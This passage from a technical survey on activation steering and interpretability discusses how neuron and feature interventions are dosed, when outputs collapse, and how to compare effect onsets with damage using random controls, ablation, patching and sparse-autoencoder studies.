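At high doses, chosen neurons and random ones can be hard to tell apart, because a strong enough push along almost any direction makes the output degenerate. In *Leverage Is Not Reach*, Liu uses the geometry of the residual stream to estimate the dose at which this happens and compares it with the dose at which a single neuron changes the behaviour.

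### From a dose to a rotation

A neuron adds a fixed vector v to the residual stream r. Liu's intervention adds t more copies of that vector:

r(t) = r + tv

Liu measures t against the amount that would make the push exactly as long as the stream, which Liu calls the coherence budget B:

B = |r| / |v|

g = t / B = t|v| / |r|

If the stream has length 40 and the neuron's vector has length 2, the budget is 20, and a dose of 6 gives g = 0.3. Here g is the relative dose from earlier, applied to one neuron. *Perturbation Probing* (Liu, 2026) had used a similar ratio for feed-forward blocks, comparing what a block writes into the stream with what the stream already contains.

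As mentioned earlier, a push affects later layers only by turning the stream, because each block first normalises its input, which roughly means dividing the vector by its own length. If v is at right angles to r, then r and tv are the two short sides of a right triangle, and the new stream is the long side. The cosine of the angle between the new stream and v is

alignment = t|v| / √(|r|² + t²|v|²) = g / √(1 + g²)

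The alignment is 0 without a push and 0.71 at a dose of one budget. It cannot exceed 1, so it rises more and more slowly. Doubling the dose from 2 to 4 budgets raises it only from 0.89 to 0.97.

Liu checked the formula on eight neurons in each of six models, and the measured alignment stayed within about 0.02 of the prediction at every dose. So the right angle is a good assumption for most neurons, though a few start with an alignment of 0.2 or more and need a corrected formula. The close match supports the geometry, but it isn't yet evidence about behaviour.

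A block normalises its input but adds its output to the original stream, so later layers' outputs count for relatively less when the stream is longer. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* isolates the effect of length by holding alignment fixed. In seven models, simple classifiers could identify the concepts from the activation's direction almost as well as from the full activation, but hardly at all from its length. But at a high alignment of 0.7, lengthening the stream by up to 20% reduced perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8, with little change in the target behaviour.

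Adding a vector multiplies the stream's length by √(1 + g²), an increase of about 5% at an alignment of 0.3 and 84% at 0.84. The added length should therefore matter little for effects that begin early, but it may help determine where the output collapses. Liu's collapse doses come from plain addition and may not apply to methods that rotate the stream without changing its length.

### Turning addition into multiplication

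Liu defines the trigger as the alignment at which the behaviour changes and the ceiling as the alignment at which the output collapses. A neuron can control the behaviour coherently if its trigger is below its ceiling. Liu detects collapse in English text by measuring the share of adjacent word pairs that are distinct, which falls when the text becomes repetitive.

The clearest example is a neuron in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. The model normally answers "3 + 4 =" with 7, but pushing along this neuron's vector makes it answer with the product, 12, from an alignment of about 0.30. Scoring is simple because the answer either equals the product or doesn't. The output begins to collapse at an alignment of about 0.75, and Liu puts the ceiling near 0.84.

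To compare these thresholds as doses, the formula has to be turned round:

g = alignment / √(1 − alignment²)

The table also includes a neuron in layer 25 of Qwen3-4B that switches the model's answers from English to Chinese.

| Neuron | Trigger | Ceiling | Trigger in budgets | Ceiling in budgets | Ceiling ÷ trigger, in budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition to multiplication | 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.31 | 1.55 | 4.9 |
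| English to Chinese | 0.32 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 1.55 | 4.6 |

The gap for the arithmetic neuron is about fivefold, but this is a generous figure. Liu estimates the trigger at 0.3 to 0.4. With a trigger of 0.4, and damage counted from the first signs of collapse at 0.75, the gap shrinks to 2.6. Both figures treat the coherence limit as the onset of damage. Liu checked that the products were correct and the text fluent, but did not test whether the model could still translate or recall facts at those doses, so the gap could be even smaller.

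Random controls suggest that the effect is specific to this neuron. Liu tested ten other neurons from the same layer with similar budgets, and none made the model multiply at any dose. The chosen neuron did so on every prompt within its working range, even when earlier examples in the prompt called for addition. Ten controls can't give a p-value below 1/11, or about 0.09, but the answers are also evidence, because a generally damaged model would be more likely to produce assorted wrong numbers than the correct product every time.

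Liu searched for a neuron that would make a model sort numbers in descending order when the prompt asked for ascending order. Steering mostly disrupted the task and scrambled the lists. Descending order appeared in 17% of cases when the list already began with its largest number and in 3% otherwise. Many unrelated neurons produced it, including a random one. A researcher who tested mainly lists that began with their largest number might have reported a weak sorting neuron.

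### How much of the answer to read

The effect onset also depends on how much text the researcher reads. At an alignment of 0.28, the language neuron switched at least half of the prompts to Chinese from the first token. At 0.20, it took 96 tokens to switch half of them, and below about 0.18 the switch never happened. A researcher who reads 96 tokens would put the onset at 0.20 budgets, while one who reads only the first token would put it at 0.29. Comparisons between the effect onset and the damage onset should therefore use outputs of the same length.

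The arithmetic neuron had no visible effect in the first six tokens at any of thirteen doses, and the product appeared by the eighth token. A test of only the next token would have found no dose at which the effect begins. Liu first describes this delay as a property of the behaviour, but concedes that part of it may come from the answer's format, since the model writes "3 × 4 =" before the result.

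Liu also had to avoid counting collapsed text as success. Near the ceiling, the language neuron still makes the model write in Chinese, but the text degenerates into repetition. A program that looks only for Chinese characters would record this as a perfect effect. Liu checked for repetition by measuring the variety of characters, because the usual check for repeated word pairs relies on spaces between words, which written Chinese does not use.

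### Where the output collapses

To test whether the budget predicts collapse, Liu took 24 random neurons from each of six models and increased the dose until the output broke down. The average collapse dose was between 1.37 and 1.65 budgets in five Qwen and Llama models, but only 0.31 in Gemma-3-4B. Two models added later, Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, collapsed at 1.79 and 1.38 budgets.

Single neurons vary widely around these averages. In Llama, the standard deviation was 29% of the mean, so many neurons collapsed between 1.0 and 1.9 budgets. The budget explained 40% to 97% of the variation in collapse dose within the six original models.

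According to Liu, Gemma is fragile because nearly all of its stream's length lies in a single dimension. Liu measures this with the participation ratio, roughly the number of dimensions that carry the length. It was 1.1 in Gemma and between 7.7 and 27.5 in the Qwen and Llama models. On the usual definition, a ratio of 1.1 means that one dimension holds about 95% of the squared length, so the rest of the stream is only about 22% as long as the whole. A push of 0.31 budgets is then about 1.4 times as long as the rest. That is close to the multiple at which the other models collapse, so Liu's explanation fits well if the large dimension contributes little to the computation.

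By the same arithmetic, the participation ratio matters only in extreme cases. Phi's ratio is 5.4, so its largest dimension can hold at most 43% of the squared length, and the rest of the stream keeps at least 75% of the full length. Across all eight models, the participation ratio correlated with the collapse dose at 0.67, which is not statistically significant with so few models.

### Predicting the thresholds in advance

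Liu then predicted the thresholds of fifteen new neurons before testing them. The neurons came from five models and were associated with refusing some requests. The ceiling predictions used the weights, one run on ordinary text, and the collapse doses already measured in each family. The trigger predictions were based on the type of behaviour, and most were 0.45.

The predicted ceilings were wrong by 0.14 on average (95% interval 0.09 to 0.23), and by about 0.07 for neurons in the first 80% of a model's layers. An error in alignment can correspond to a large error in dose because alignment rises slowly near its maximum. If the predicted ceiling is 0.82 and the true one is 0.68, the collapse dose is 0.93 budgets instead of the predicted 1.43.

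The predictions were also no more accurate than a single number per family. The average for random neurons gives a ceiling of 0.83 in every Qwen and Llama model and 0.30 in Gemma. Using these values for the fourteen neurons whose ceiling Liu had predicted produces the same average error, 0.14. Liu's adjustments for individual models and layers therefore did not measurably improve the predictions on this sample. The result supports the view that the ceiling depends mostly on the model, not the neuron.

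Liu correctly predicted whether coherent control was possible for 11 of the 15 neurons. Ten of the neurons were controllable, so answering "controllable" every time would have been correct for ten. One extra correct prediction is no evidence of predictive skill, so Liu treats the ceiling error as the main result.

The dose at which the effect began (the trigger) was much less predictable than the dose at which collapse began (the ceiling). For Qwen and Llama neurons in the first 80% of the layers, the ceilings ranged from 0.64 to 0.87, or from 0.83 to 1.76 budgets. The triggers ranged from 0.22 to 0.70, or from 0.23 to 0.98 budgets. Measured in budgets, the ceilings varied by a factor of about two and the triggers by a factor of more than four, although all of these neurons affected the same behaviour.

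Liu tried to predict the trigger from the response to very small doses and from the curvature of the response, but neither worked. In one model, the neurons that control the behaviour averaged 0.16 on the small-dose measure, and random neurons from the same layers averaged 0.13. Typical triggers differed between behaviours and were near 0.3 for the arithmetic and language neurons, 0.45 for refusal, and 0.6 for neurons that lock the model into a fixed form of answer, such as claiming that every simple sum is impossible.

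### Is the rule more than a definition?

The rule that coherent control requires a trigger below the ceiling is close to a tautology, as Liu concedes. It makes a testable prediction only if researchers know both thresholds before testing the neuron. At present, they have partial advance knowledge of the ceiling and almost none of the trigger.

Liu stated in advance what would count against the rule, including a neuron whose trigger lies below its predicted ceiling but which gives no coherent control in a careful series of doses. A neuron that never responds has no trigger, so Liu records it as a separate kind of failure that leaves the rule intact. This choice makes sense, but it removes one of the most likely ways for the rule to fail.

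One neuron appeared to contradict the rule because it gave coherent control even though its measured trigger (0.67) was above its measured ceiling (0.57). Liu then found that the low ceiling came from pushing in the opposite direction, which caused collapse without changing the behaviour. In the direction that did change the behaviour, the trigger was about 0.40 and there was no collapse up to 0.85. The correction is convincing, although Liu made it after seeing the contradiction. It applies to any selectivity gap, because the effect and damage onsets should come from the same sign of steering.

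Liu, the paper's only author, selected the neurons, made the predictions and reinterpreted the misses. Each worked example also uses only about a dozen prompts. An independent test on neurons someone else chose would be more useful than measuring the ceiling error more precisely.

### Three ways to have no clean range

Liu found three reasons why no dose of a neuron gives coherent control.

The first is that the output collapses before the behaviour would be expected to change. Gemma's ceiling is about 0.30, while the typical trigger for refusal is 0.45. The 0.45 figure comes from other models, though, because the collapse in Gemma hides any trigger its neurons may have.

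A model's architecture can also limit the dose that a single neuron can deliver. In most of the models, setting a neuron's activation to a very high value has the same effect as adding its vector directly to the stream. Gemma, however, normalises the output of the feed-forward block before adding it to the stream, which limits how much one neuron can contribute. Liu set the activations of four Gemma neurons as high as 80, but alignment never exceeded 0.19 and the text stayed coherent. A researcher who used only this method would find neither an effect nor damage, and might wrongly conclude that the direction is harmless at any dose. Adding the same vector directly to the stream raised alignment to 0.9, far beyond the point of collapse.

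Finally, a neuron may sit too near the output to change the behaviour at all. Two Qwen neurons, 89% and 94% of the way through their models, had no effect on the behaviour at any dose that left the output coherent. Liu attributes this to too few layers remaining to turn the push into a different decision. That can't be the whole explanation, because a Llama neuron 97% of the way through its model did control the behaviour. The selectivity gap can also be narrow or absent for other reasons, some unrelated to this geometry.

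### Why an early effect is the main evidence

If most neurons in a model collapse its output at about the same relative dose, then a late collapse is not evidence that a particular neuron has a specific role. For the Qwen and Llama models, the ratio of collapse dose to effect onset is roughly

1.5 / effect onset in budgets

If the collapse begins at 1.5 budgets, an effect onset of 0.3 gives a ratio of 5, and an onset of 0.75 gives a ratio of 2. The ratio adds almost no information beyond the effect onset. In the earlier Bayes' rule calculation, a collapse at 1.5 budgets is about as probable under generic disruption as under a specific mechanism, so it should hardly change the researcher's estimate. An effect at 0.3 budgets is more informative, because intervening on random neurons rarely turns addition into multiplication at that level.

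Anthropic found that 29 features all shared the same safe range on a knowledge test, which is consistent with this account. This suggests that the shared limit may also apply to some losses of ability that come before a full collapse, although those doses were not expressed in budgets.

A researcher comparing neurons within one model should therefore compare their effect onsets with those of random neurons, and treat the late collapse as a precondition for the comparison. An early onset is strong evidence when random pushes almost never produce the effect, as with multiplication, and weak evidence when the behaviour is a choice between two answers.

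Gaps are harder to compare between models. A neuron with an effect onset of 0.3 budgets would have almost no gap in Gemma but a gap of about 5 in Llama. The difference would come from Gemma's fragility, not from the neuron. Reporting the collapse dose of random neurons beside each gap would let readers see this.

### Damage before the collapse

Liu's ceiling does not show where smaller losses begin. Taimeskhanov and colleagues partly answer this with a simplified model that leaves out normalisation and treats a concept as a set of words. For each word z, let M(z) be its average log-probability in contexts about the target concept minus its average in the comparison contexts. In this model, steering with strength α multiplies the probability of each word by e^(αM(z)), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

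For small doses, the probability of the target concept then changes roughly in proportion to α. The average error on ordinary text grows with the square of the dose, as noted earlier, and the theory also gives the coefficient:

increase in error ≈ ½Vα²

V is the variance of M(z) over the words the model might produce, averaged over contexts. The damage has no linear term in α because the unsteered model is assumed to predict this text as well as possible, so a small step in any direction does very little damage. Directions that affect different words very differently have a large V and start to do damage at a smaller α.

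According to this formula, any dose above zero causes some damage, so researchers set the damage onset by choosing how much damage to tolerate. For a tolerance T, the onset is √(2T/V), so quadrupling the tolerance only doubles the onset.

The gap can change when the researcher lowers both thresholds by the same factor. Suppose a dose of α raises the target effect by 10α percentage points and the error by 0.01α² nats. With thresholds of 20 points and 0.16 nats, the effect begins at a dose of 2 and the damage at 4, a ratio of 2. If both thresholds are divided by four, to 5 points and 0.04 nats, the effect begins at 0.5 and the damage at 2, a ratio of 4, even though the network and the direction are the same. So any direction that moves the target at all can have a wide gap if the thresholds are small enough, which is another reason to apply the same thresholds to random directions.

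The formula describes average error, which can rise while performance on a particular task improves. It also holds only for doses near zero. At higher doses, most words related to the target become more probable, reach a peak and then decline, while a few words take up most of the probability. Words unrelated to the target peak at lower doses. Between those peaks there can be a useful range, in which target words are still becoming more probable and the output has not yet narrowed to a handful of words. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also found this rise and fall in real models. At a strength of 200, steering towards joy put words such as "happiness" and "ecstatic" among the most likely next words.

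Normalisation causes both Liu's ceiling and the loss of any dependence on the prompt at very large doses, because it leaves little but the steering direction. The proof by Taimeskhanov and colleagues covers only the limit of large doses, but Liu's measurements suggest that for single neurons the output is already unusable at about 1.5 budgets in most of the models.

They recommend first finding the largest dose at which the output does not degenerate, then searching smaller doses for the strongest effect within a stated tolerance for lost quality.

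The smooth response in their theory seems to conflict with Liu's failure to find any useful signal at small doses. Liu may have missed a signal because the models always wrote the most probable token, so a change in probability did not show in the output until another token overtook it. Liu's small-dose measure did not include the difference in log-probability between the two competing outputs. The experiment on 3,000 records described earlier used such a difference, and the effects of weak pushes predicted those of stronger ones well.

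### Damage that depends on the component

Components in a model that share a ceiling can still differ in the damage they cause below it. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) tested 300 sparse-autoencoder features in each of four language models. Duan added each feature's direction once to the last token's activation and counted how many features in a later layer changed by more than a small amount. To avoid penalising features simply for being powerful, Duan divided this count by the size of the change in the model's output scores.

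The reasoning behind the forecasts is that, for a small push, the change in another feature is approximately

change in feature j ≈ α × (sensitivity of feature j · steering direction)

A direction that overlaps with what many other features respond to should therefore disturb many of them. Before steering, Duan estimated this overlap from measurements including how close the direction is to those of other features, how often the features are active together, and how strongly the direction directly affects the output scores.

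These measurements predicted the number of disturbed features fairly well. The rank correlation between prediction and result was 0.56 in GPT-2 small, 0.61 in Pythia-70M, 0.38 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.63 in Llama-3.1-8B. Duan then used the predictions to pick 25 Llama features expected to be clean and 25 expected to be messy, and steered with them on new text. The clean group disturbed 0.209 features per unit of effect, about a quarter fewer than the messy group's 0.281 (p = 0.0001). The two groups changed the output scores by almost the same amount, so the clean features were not just weaker.

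The method worked less well in other models. The reduction was 13% in GPT-2 small and 4% in Gemma, with no clear difference in Pythia. The best single predictor also differed between models, so a researcher would have to refit the forecast for each one.

Duan's results show that damage can depend on the component as well as the model, but they don't show where damage begins. Most of the experiments used one strength, and a changed feature does not necessarily mean a lost ability. Some of the changed features may be part of the intended effect, since Duan did not specify a target behaviour for each feature. In GPT-2 small, where Duan did vary the strength, clean features caused less collateral damage at strengths of 0.5 and 1, but this advantage weakened at 2. Components may differ most at low strengths and become more alike as strength increases, but three strengths in one small model are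 not enough to establish this.

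## What does a narrow or absent gap mean?

If an intervention changes the target behaviour only at doses that also damage other abilities, the result neither supports nor refutes the hypothesis of a specific mechanism. A component can do a particular job and still show no gap, either because other behaviours depend on that job or because the experiment has a fault, such as a poorly estimated direction or a dose series that starts too high.

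Extending the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule shows why it is worth finding out whether a fault in the experiment hid the gap. In that calculation, a missing gap had a probability of 0.4 under a specific mechanism and 0.9 under generic disruption, and it lowered the researcher's estimate of the probability of a specific mechanism from 20% to 10%. Suppose that 30 in 100 experiments have a fault that hides any gap, whichever hypothesis is true. Of 100 experiments on components with a specific role, 40 show no gap, 30 of them because of a fault. Of 100 experiments on generically disruptive components, 90 show no gap, 30 of them because of a fault.

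If a researcher finds a fault, the probability returns to 20%, because faults are equally common under both hypotheses. Ruling out faults leaves 10 experiments against 60, so the odds fall from 1/4 to 1/24, a probability of 4%. Most of those 10 experiments involve components whose function other behaviours also need.

### Components that other behaviours need

Yu, Wang and colleagues (*The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, 2024) found that removing a single weight out of billions, which they call a super weight, can raise a model's perplexity about a thousandfold and reduce its accuracy to guessing. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, 2026) repeated the test in five models, using the positions Yu and colleagues had published, and all five collapsed. In OLMo-1B, perplexity rose by a factor of 3,663, and accuracy on ARC-Easy,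 a set of four-option science questions, fell from 61% to 27%.

If a researcher removed such a weight to test for a role in arithmetic, arithmetic would fail along with everything else. The weight may still do a particular job. In OLMo-1B, Subramanian and colleagues found nine weights that produced the largest activation spikes on all 1,000 text samples, while the next most consistent weight did so on only 63%. These nine weights apparently do the same thing whatever the text is about. The absence of a gap is therefore evidence against calling such a weight an arithmetic component, but not against arithmetic depending on it.

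Unrelated behaviours would fail at about the same dose if they all depended on the component, but also if the intervention disrupted the network generally. A matched control separates these explanations, because a random intervention of the same size should do little harm if the component itself matters. Subramanian and colleagues made a similar comparison by training weights instead of removing them. Training only the 4,096 weights they ranked highest as super weights reduced OLMo-1B's accuracy to 26%, while training the same number of randomly chosen weights in the same type of matrix raised it to 64%. Size alone doesn't explain a weight's importance either, since removing the largest weights in five other models had no measurable effect.

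Measuring the target by probability and the control by accuracy can create a misleading gap. For example, removing the super weights from OLMo-7B raised perplexity from 9.6 to 42,024 but lowered ARC-Easy accuracy only from 73% to 61%.

Other components serve only a few functions. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, steered Llama 3.1 with features from sparse autoencoders. One feature in layer 29, labeled "references to coffee", was also active on "coffin" because both words contain the token "coff". When they steered strongly against this feature, the model completed a sentence about a funeral with words such as "casket" instead of "coffin".

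If the hypothesis is that the feature supports the concept of coffee, losing the word "coffin" is collateral damage, and it would probably begin at about the same dose as the target effect. But the model evidently retained the concept of a coffin, so a better hypothesis is that the feature supports the token the two words share. Both losses would then be part of the target effect, and the gap could be wide.

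With this kind of sharing, one or two behaviours should fail early while most survive to much higher doses. A researcher can detect it by reporting a separate onset for every damage test and looking for what the early failures have in common. The revised hypothesis then needs to be tested on new examples, such as the word "coffer". Otherwise the researcher has only reclassified the damage as part of the target effect. The researcher may also be able to split the direction in two, and if each half has its own gap, the original direction was too broad.

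### Badly estimated directions

A flat dose curve can mean that the steering direction is wrong. The blog post *Same recipe, different curves* describes an attempt to make three models write more or less formally, using directions estimated from 69 pairs of contrasting examples. In Mistral-7B, neither sign of steering had much effect, which made the model look resistant. Positive steering could not have raised the score much, because the unsteered model already scored 4.83 on a scale that ends at 5. But negative steering barely lowered the score, even though there was plenty of room for it to fall.

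The author then re-estimated the direction from random subsets containing 70% of the pairs. A good estimate should change little between subsets, giving cosines close to 1. The sentiment direction in the same model, which steered well, had a cosine of 0.95. The formality directions had cosines of −0.81, −0.29 and 0.69, so whether a positive dose meant more or less formal depended on the examples in the subset.

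The post concludes that the direction was noise and that more data could not have fixed it. The first conclusion is only partly right, because two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions almost never have a cosine as large as 0.7 or 0.8 in absolute value. More likely, the method kept finding a strong direction that has little to do with formality, so its sign was arbitrary.

The second conclusion goes beyond the evidence. The formality direction in Qwen2.5-7B also looked unstable at 70% of the pairs, but its cosine rose from 0.64 there to 0.97 at 90%. The post gives no figure at 90% for Mistral. Some of Qwen's improvement comes from overlap, though, since any two 90% subsets share at least 80% of all the pairs. Comparing directions estimated from two halves that share no pairs would be a stricter test.

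A direction that is only partly wrong can narrow the gap without flattening the curve. Suppose the cosine between the estimated and the true direction is c. A push of length L then moves the activation by only cL along the true direction, so reaching the target effect takes 1/c times the dose. If damage depends mainly on the total length of the push, its onset hardly changes, so

measured gap ≈ c × true gap

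If a network's true gap is 4, a cosine of 0.5 gives a measured gap of 2. In the same network, a cosine of 0.2 gives a measured gap of 0.8, which leaves no clean dose.

A completely wrong direction may do little harm at moderate doses. At a relative dose of 0.284, Mistral lost about 5 percentage points on both MMLU and GSM8K, while Llama-3.1-8B lost 22 and 19. The post attributes Mistral's smaller losses to its useless direction, but Mistral may also be more robust. Steering Mistral along the stable sentiment direction at the same dose would help settle whether it is.

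### The wrong layer, sign or starting dose

Ronge and colleagues found that steering Llama worked best in the middle layers, while steering in early layers tended to make its output chaotic and steering in late layers had little influence. They did not measure this systematically, but *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a large benchmark, provides some numbers. It tested steering two Gemma models towards 500 concepts at each of four layers. A judge model gave every answer three scores from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

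Steering with the difference between average activations scored 0.297 at layer 10 of the smaller model and 0.178 at layer 20. In the larger model, it scored 0.322 at layer 20 and 0.158 at layer 31. Each layer had its own list of concepts, but the two lists for each model seem about equally hard, because written instructions, which don't involve a layer, scored almost the same on both (0.698 and 0.731 for the smaller model, 1.075 and 1.072 for the larger). The choice of layer alone can apparently lower the score by 40% to 50%.

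A researcher can repeat the dose series at several layers and confirm the best layer on new prompts. Testing only one late layer is risky, because Liu found late neurons that changed nothing at any dose that kept the output coherent.

An intervention with the wrong sign can also cause damage without affecting the target, as happened with the neuron that seemed to contradict Liu's rule. Running the dose series with both signs shows whether this is the case.

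A dose series can also start above the clean range. In *Same recipe, different curves*, the formality effect in Qwen peaked at a relative dose of 0.04 to 0.055 and then declined as the text degenerated. In Llama, the effect was still growing at 0.197, the last coherent dose. A researcher who started at that dose in Qwen would take the first measurement at 3.6 times the dose that worked best there.

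Qwen's test scores show how much the conclusion could depend on the doses tested. At a relative dose of 0.044, it scored 61% on MMLU and 47% on GSM8K, compared with 57% and 54% without steering. At 0.284 it scored zero on both, which is far below guessing on MMLU, so the model had probably stopped giving readable answers. A series that starts too high shows damage even at its lowest dose. Researchers can check for this by halving that dose until both the effect and the damage disappear. The gap is absent if the effect disappears first.

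### Backup components

Ablating a component may have little effect because later components compensate for the loss, which Rushing and Nanda (2024) call self-repair in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. They measured it by comparing a head's direct effect with the drop in the correct next token's score (its logit) when the head is ablated. The direct effect is what the head's output adds to that logit without going through later components. If nothing compensates, the logit should drop by that amount.

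self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit, but ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, or 60% of the head's contribution.

Self-repair can narrow the selectivity gap by raising the dose needed to produce the target effect. For example, if the effect counts once the logit has fallen by 0.2, removing 40% of the head's output might be enough without repair. With repair that offsets the same proportion of the effect at every dose, all of the output might have to be removed, which is 2.5 times the dose. If the control behaviours have no backup, their damage still begins at the same dose as before, so the gap shrinks by a factor of 2.5.

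Repair in real models is less regular than this. Rushing and Nanda ablated the heads of Pythia-1B one at a time on a million tokens of text, replacing each head's output with its output on unrelated text. On average, the model partly compensated for the loss of many heads, but the amount of compensation varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes later components overcorrected, and the model predicted the right token better without the head.

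Some of the repair needs no backup component at all. Removing a head's output often makes the residual stream shorter, and the final normalisation divides by that length, so everything still in the stream counts for more. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If a component directly adds 0.5 to a logit of 10, and ablating it makes the residual stream 2% shorter, normalisation scales up the remaining 9.5 by about 2%. The logit then falls by about 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no other component has done anything different. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to normalisation. This effect is also another reason to be careful with zero ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it mattered most, zeroing the head's output shortened the stream every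 time, while replacing it with output from other text did so 91% of the time.

To test for self-repair, a researcher can freeze the later components at the values they had before the ablation and repeat the dose series. If the effect now begins at a lower dose, those components were compensating. Freezing also blocks any normal effect the head has through later components. Ablating the suspected backups together with the head avoids this problem, but the control must then remove the same number of heads.

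### When patching and ablation disagree

Redundancy can hide a component's role even if no other component reacts to its removal. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proved this for an idealised network in which each component adds a term to a score, and the sign of the score determines the decision. Let a component contribute a on the input under test and a′ on a second input with the opposite decision. Then

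patching changes the score by a′ − a

ablation changes the score by −a

The first depends on how much the component differs between the two inputs, and the second on the component's level on the input under test, so neither limits the other.

Khemais constructs a case in which patching any one component flips the decision but ablating any one does not. In the three-head version, the score is 0.5 plus the heads' contributions, and a positive score means yes. On the first input each head contributes −0.5, so the score is −1 and the answer is no. On the second input each contributes 1, so the score is 3.5 and the answer is yes. Patching one head from the second input into the first raises the score to 0.5, so the answer becomes yes. Ablating that head instead removes its −0.5 and raises the score only to −0.5, so the answer is still no.

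| Intervention on the first input | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | no |
| Ablate one head | −0.5 | no |
| Patch one head | 0.5 | yes |
| Ablate all three heads | 0.5 | yes |

The two methods disagree partly because their doses differ: the patch changes the head's contribution three times as much as the ablation does. Flipping the answer with one head takes a change of more than 1, but removing the head completely provides only 0.5. A series that stops at complete removal therefore has no effect onset, and a researcher might dismiss a head that contributes as much as any other, even though ablating all three heads together reveals their role.

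The proof assumes that the remaining components behave exactly as before, so it describes redundancy without repair, but a real network can have both. In small transformers trained on an artificial task, Khemais found a place where a single patch overshot the expected output, although most answers survived ablation there. That matches the theorem but doesn't show how common such cases are in large language models. If a patch succeeds but ablation has no effect, that is therefore a reason to look for redundancy, not yet evidence that the component is specific.

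### Gaps for sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a network's activation as a weighted sum of feature directions, and a feature's own activation is its weight in that sum. A researcher can steer the network by adding a feature's direction or by clamping the feature's activation (holding it at a fixed value). In most published experiments with these features, the range of steering strengths between too weak and too strong is narrow.

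In 2024 Anthropic showed Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge because Anthropic had turned up one of its features. A later experiment tried to make Llama-3.1-8B do the same with the Eiffel Tower by steering a feature in layer 15, and evaluated the output with the same three scores as AxBench. Weak steering had no effect, and strong steering produced endless repetition. The best strength was about half the length of a typical activation. On 400 prompts, it gave average scores of 1.03 for mentioning the tower, 1.35 for following instructions and 0.78 for fluency. The overall score was 0.44, compared with 1.67 for telling the model to mention the tower.

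Part of the narrowness came from differences between prompts. At a coefficient of 8, the model answered "Who are you?" as a large metal structure, and at 11 it produced gibberish. When the prompt asked for business ideas, a coefficient of 8 had no obvious effect, and at 11 the model mentioned the tower. Each prompt had a usable coefficient, but neither coefficient worked for both, so averaging across prompts could hide a gap that exists for every prompt.

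Some of the damage also came from how the program selected words. Penalising repetition and making the selection less random improved fluency without weakening the effect. Clamping the feature instead of adding to it made the Eiffel Tower appear more often without further damage. Steering with eight Eiffel Tower features at once hardly helped.

*Mind the Performance Gap* tested a commercial tool, Goodfire's Auto Steer, which chooses features and their strengths from a written description of the desired behaviour. The experiment used 171 MMLU questions and 14 behaviours, such as being humorous or concise. Judge models scored behaviour and coherence on five-point scales.

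| Model | Method | Behaviour | Coherence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | No instruction | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64% |
| | Written instruction | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66% |
| | Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46% |
| Llama, 70B | No instruction | 3.09 | 4.95 | 86% |
| | Written instruction | 3.11 | 4.95 | 87% |
| | Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73% |

The instruction did no harm, but it also had very little effect, especially in the larger model, so it and steering were not compared at equal effect. The damage from steering varied a lot between behaviours. In the smaller model, steering towards a concise style left accuracy at 61%, while steering towards an educational style reduced it to 25%, the level of guessing. Since the tool supplied only one strength per behaviour, the results don't show whether weaker steering would have avoided the damage.

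AxBench tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, chose the best on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half. Steering with sparse-autoencoder features scored 0.165 on average, compared with 0.239 for the difference of average activations and 0.894 for written instructions. An answer scores at least 1 unless it gets a zero on one of the three scales, so an average of 0.165 means that at most about one answer in six contained the concept, followed the instruction at least partly and was readable. The low average doesn't show whether damage began before the effect, because a zero can also mean that the concept was absent.

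In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) added an important control. They found a feature in layer 6 of Microsoft's small model Phi-3 Mini that made the model refuse more requests, and clamped the feature at 10 or 12.

| Clamped at | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58% | 6% | 69% | 83% |
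| 10 | 91% | 41% | 59% | 70% |
| 12 | 96% | 68% | 36% | 36% |

Both the effect and the damage were substantial at a dose of 10, and early trials had suggested that the output mostly began to change only above that dose. With a threshold of 10 percentage points for both, there is no sign of a dose that produces the effect without the damage. The feature also seems to promote refusal in general, since the odds of refusing rose about sevenfold for unsafe requests and elevenfold for safe ones.

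O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the steered model's answers to the benchmarks, so refusals did not cause the lower test scores. When they steered with an unrelated feature that made the model talk about philosophy, accuracy fell by similar or larger amounts. Most of the damage therefore probably came from this way of steering, and is weak evidence about the refusal feature itself. The choice of layer may also have contributed. O'Brien and colleagues chose layer 6 because the autoencoder trained best there, whereas Ronge and colleagues had their best results in middle layers.

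### "Represents" and "controls"

These results count against the claim that a feature controls a concept, if control means being able to change the concept without affecting other abilities. They are weaker evidence about whether the feature represents the concept. Ronge and colleagues use Freiesleben's definition, under which part of a network represents a concept if it becomes active when the concept is in the input and manipulating it changes the role the concept plays in the output. A feature could meet both conditions even if every dose that changes the concept also has side effects. O'Brien and colleagues' claim that their feature mediates refusal is also compatible with side effects, because they mean that intervening on the feature reliably changes behaviour in an interpretable way.

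AxBench provides direct evidence that a feature can be a good sign that a concept is present and still be a poor means of changing the output. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the feature that best detected each concept, detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

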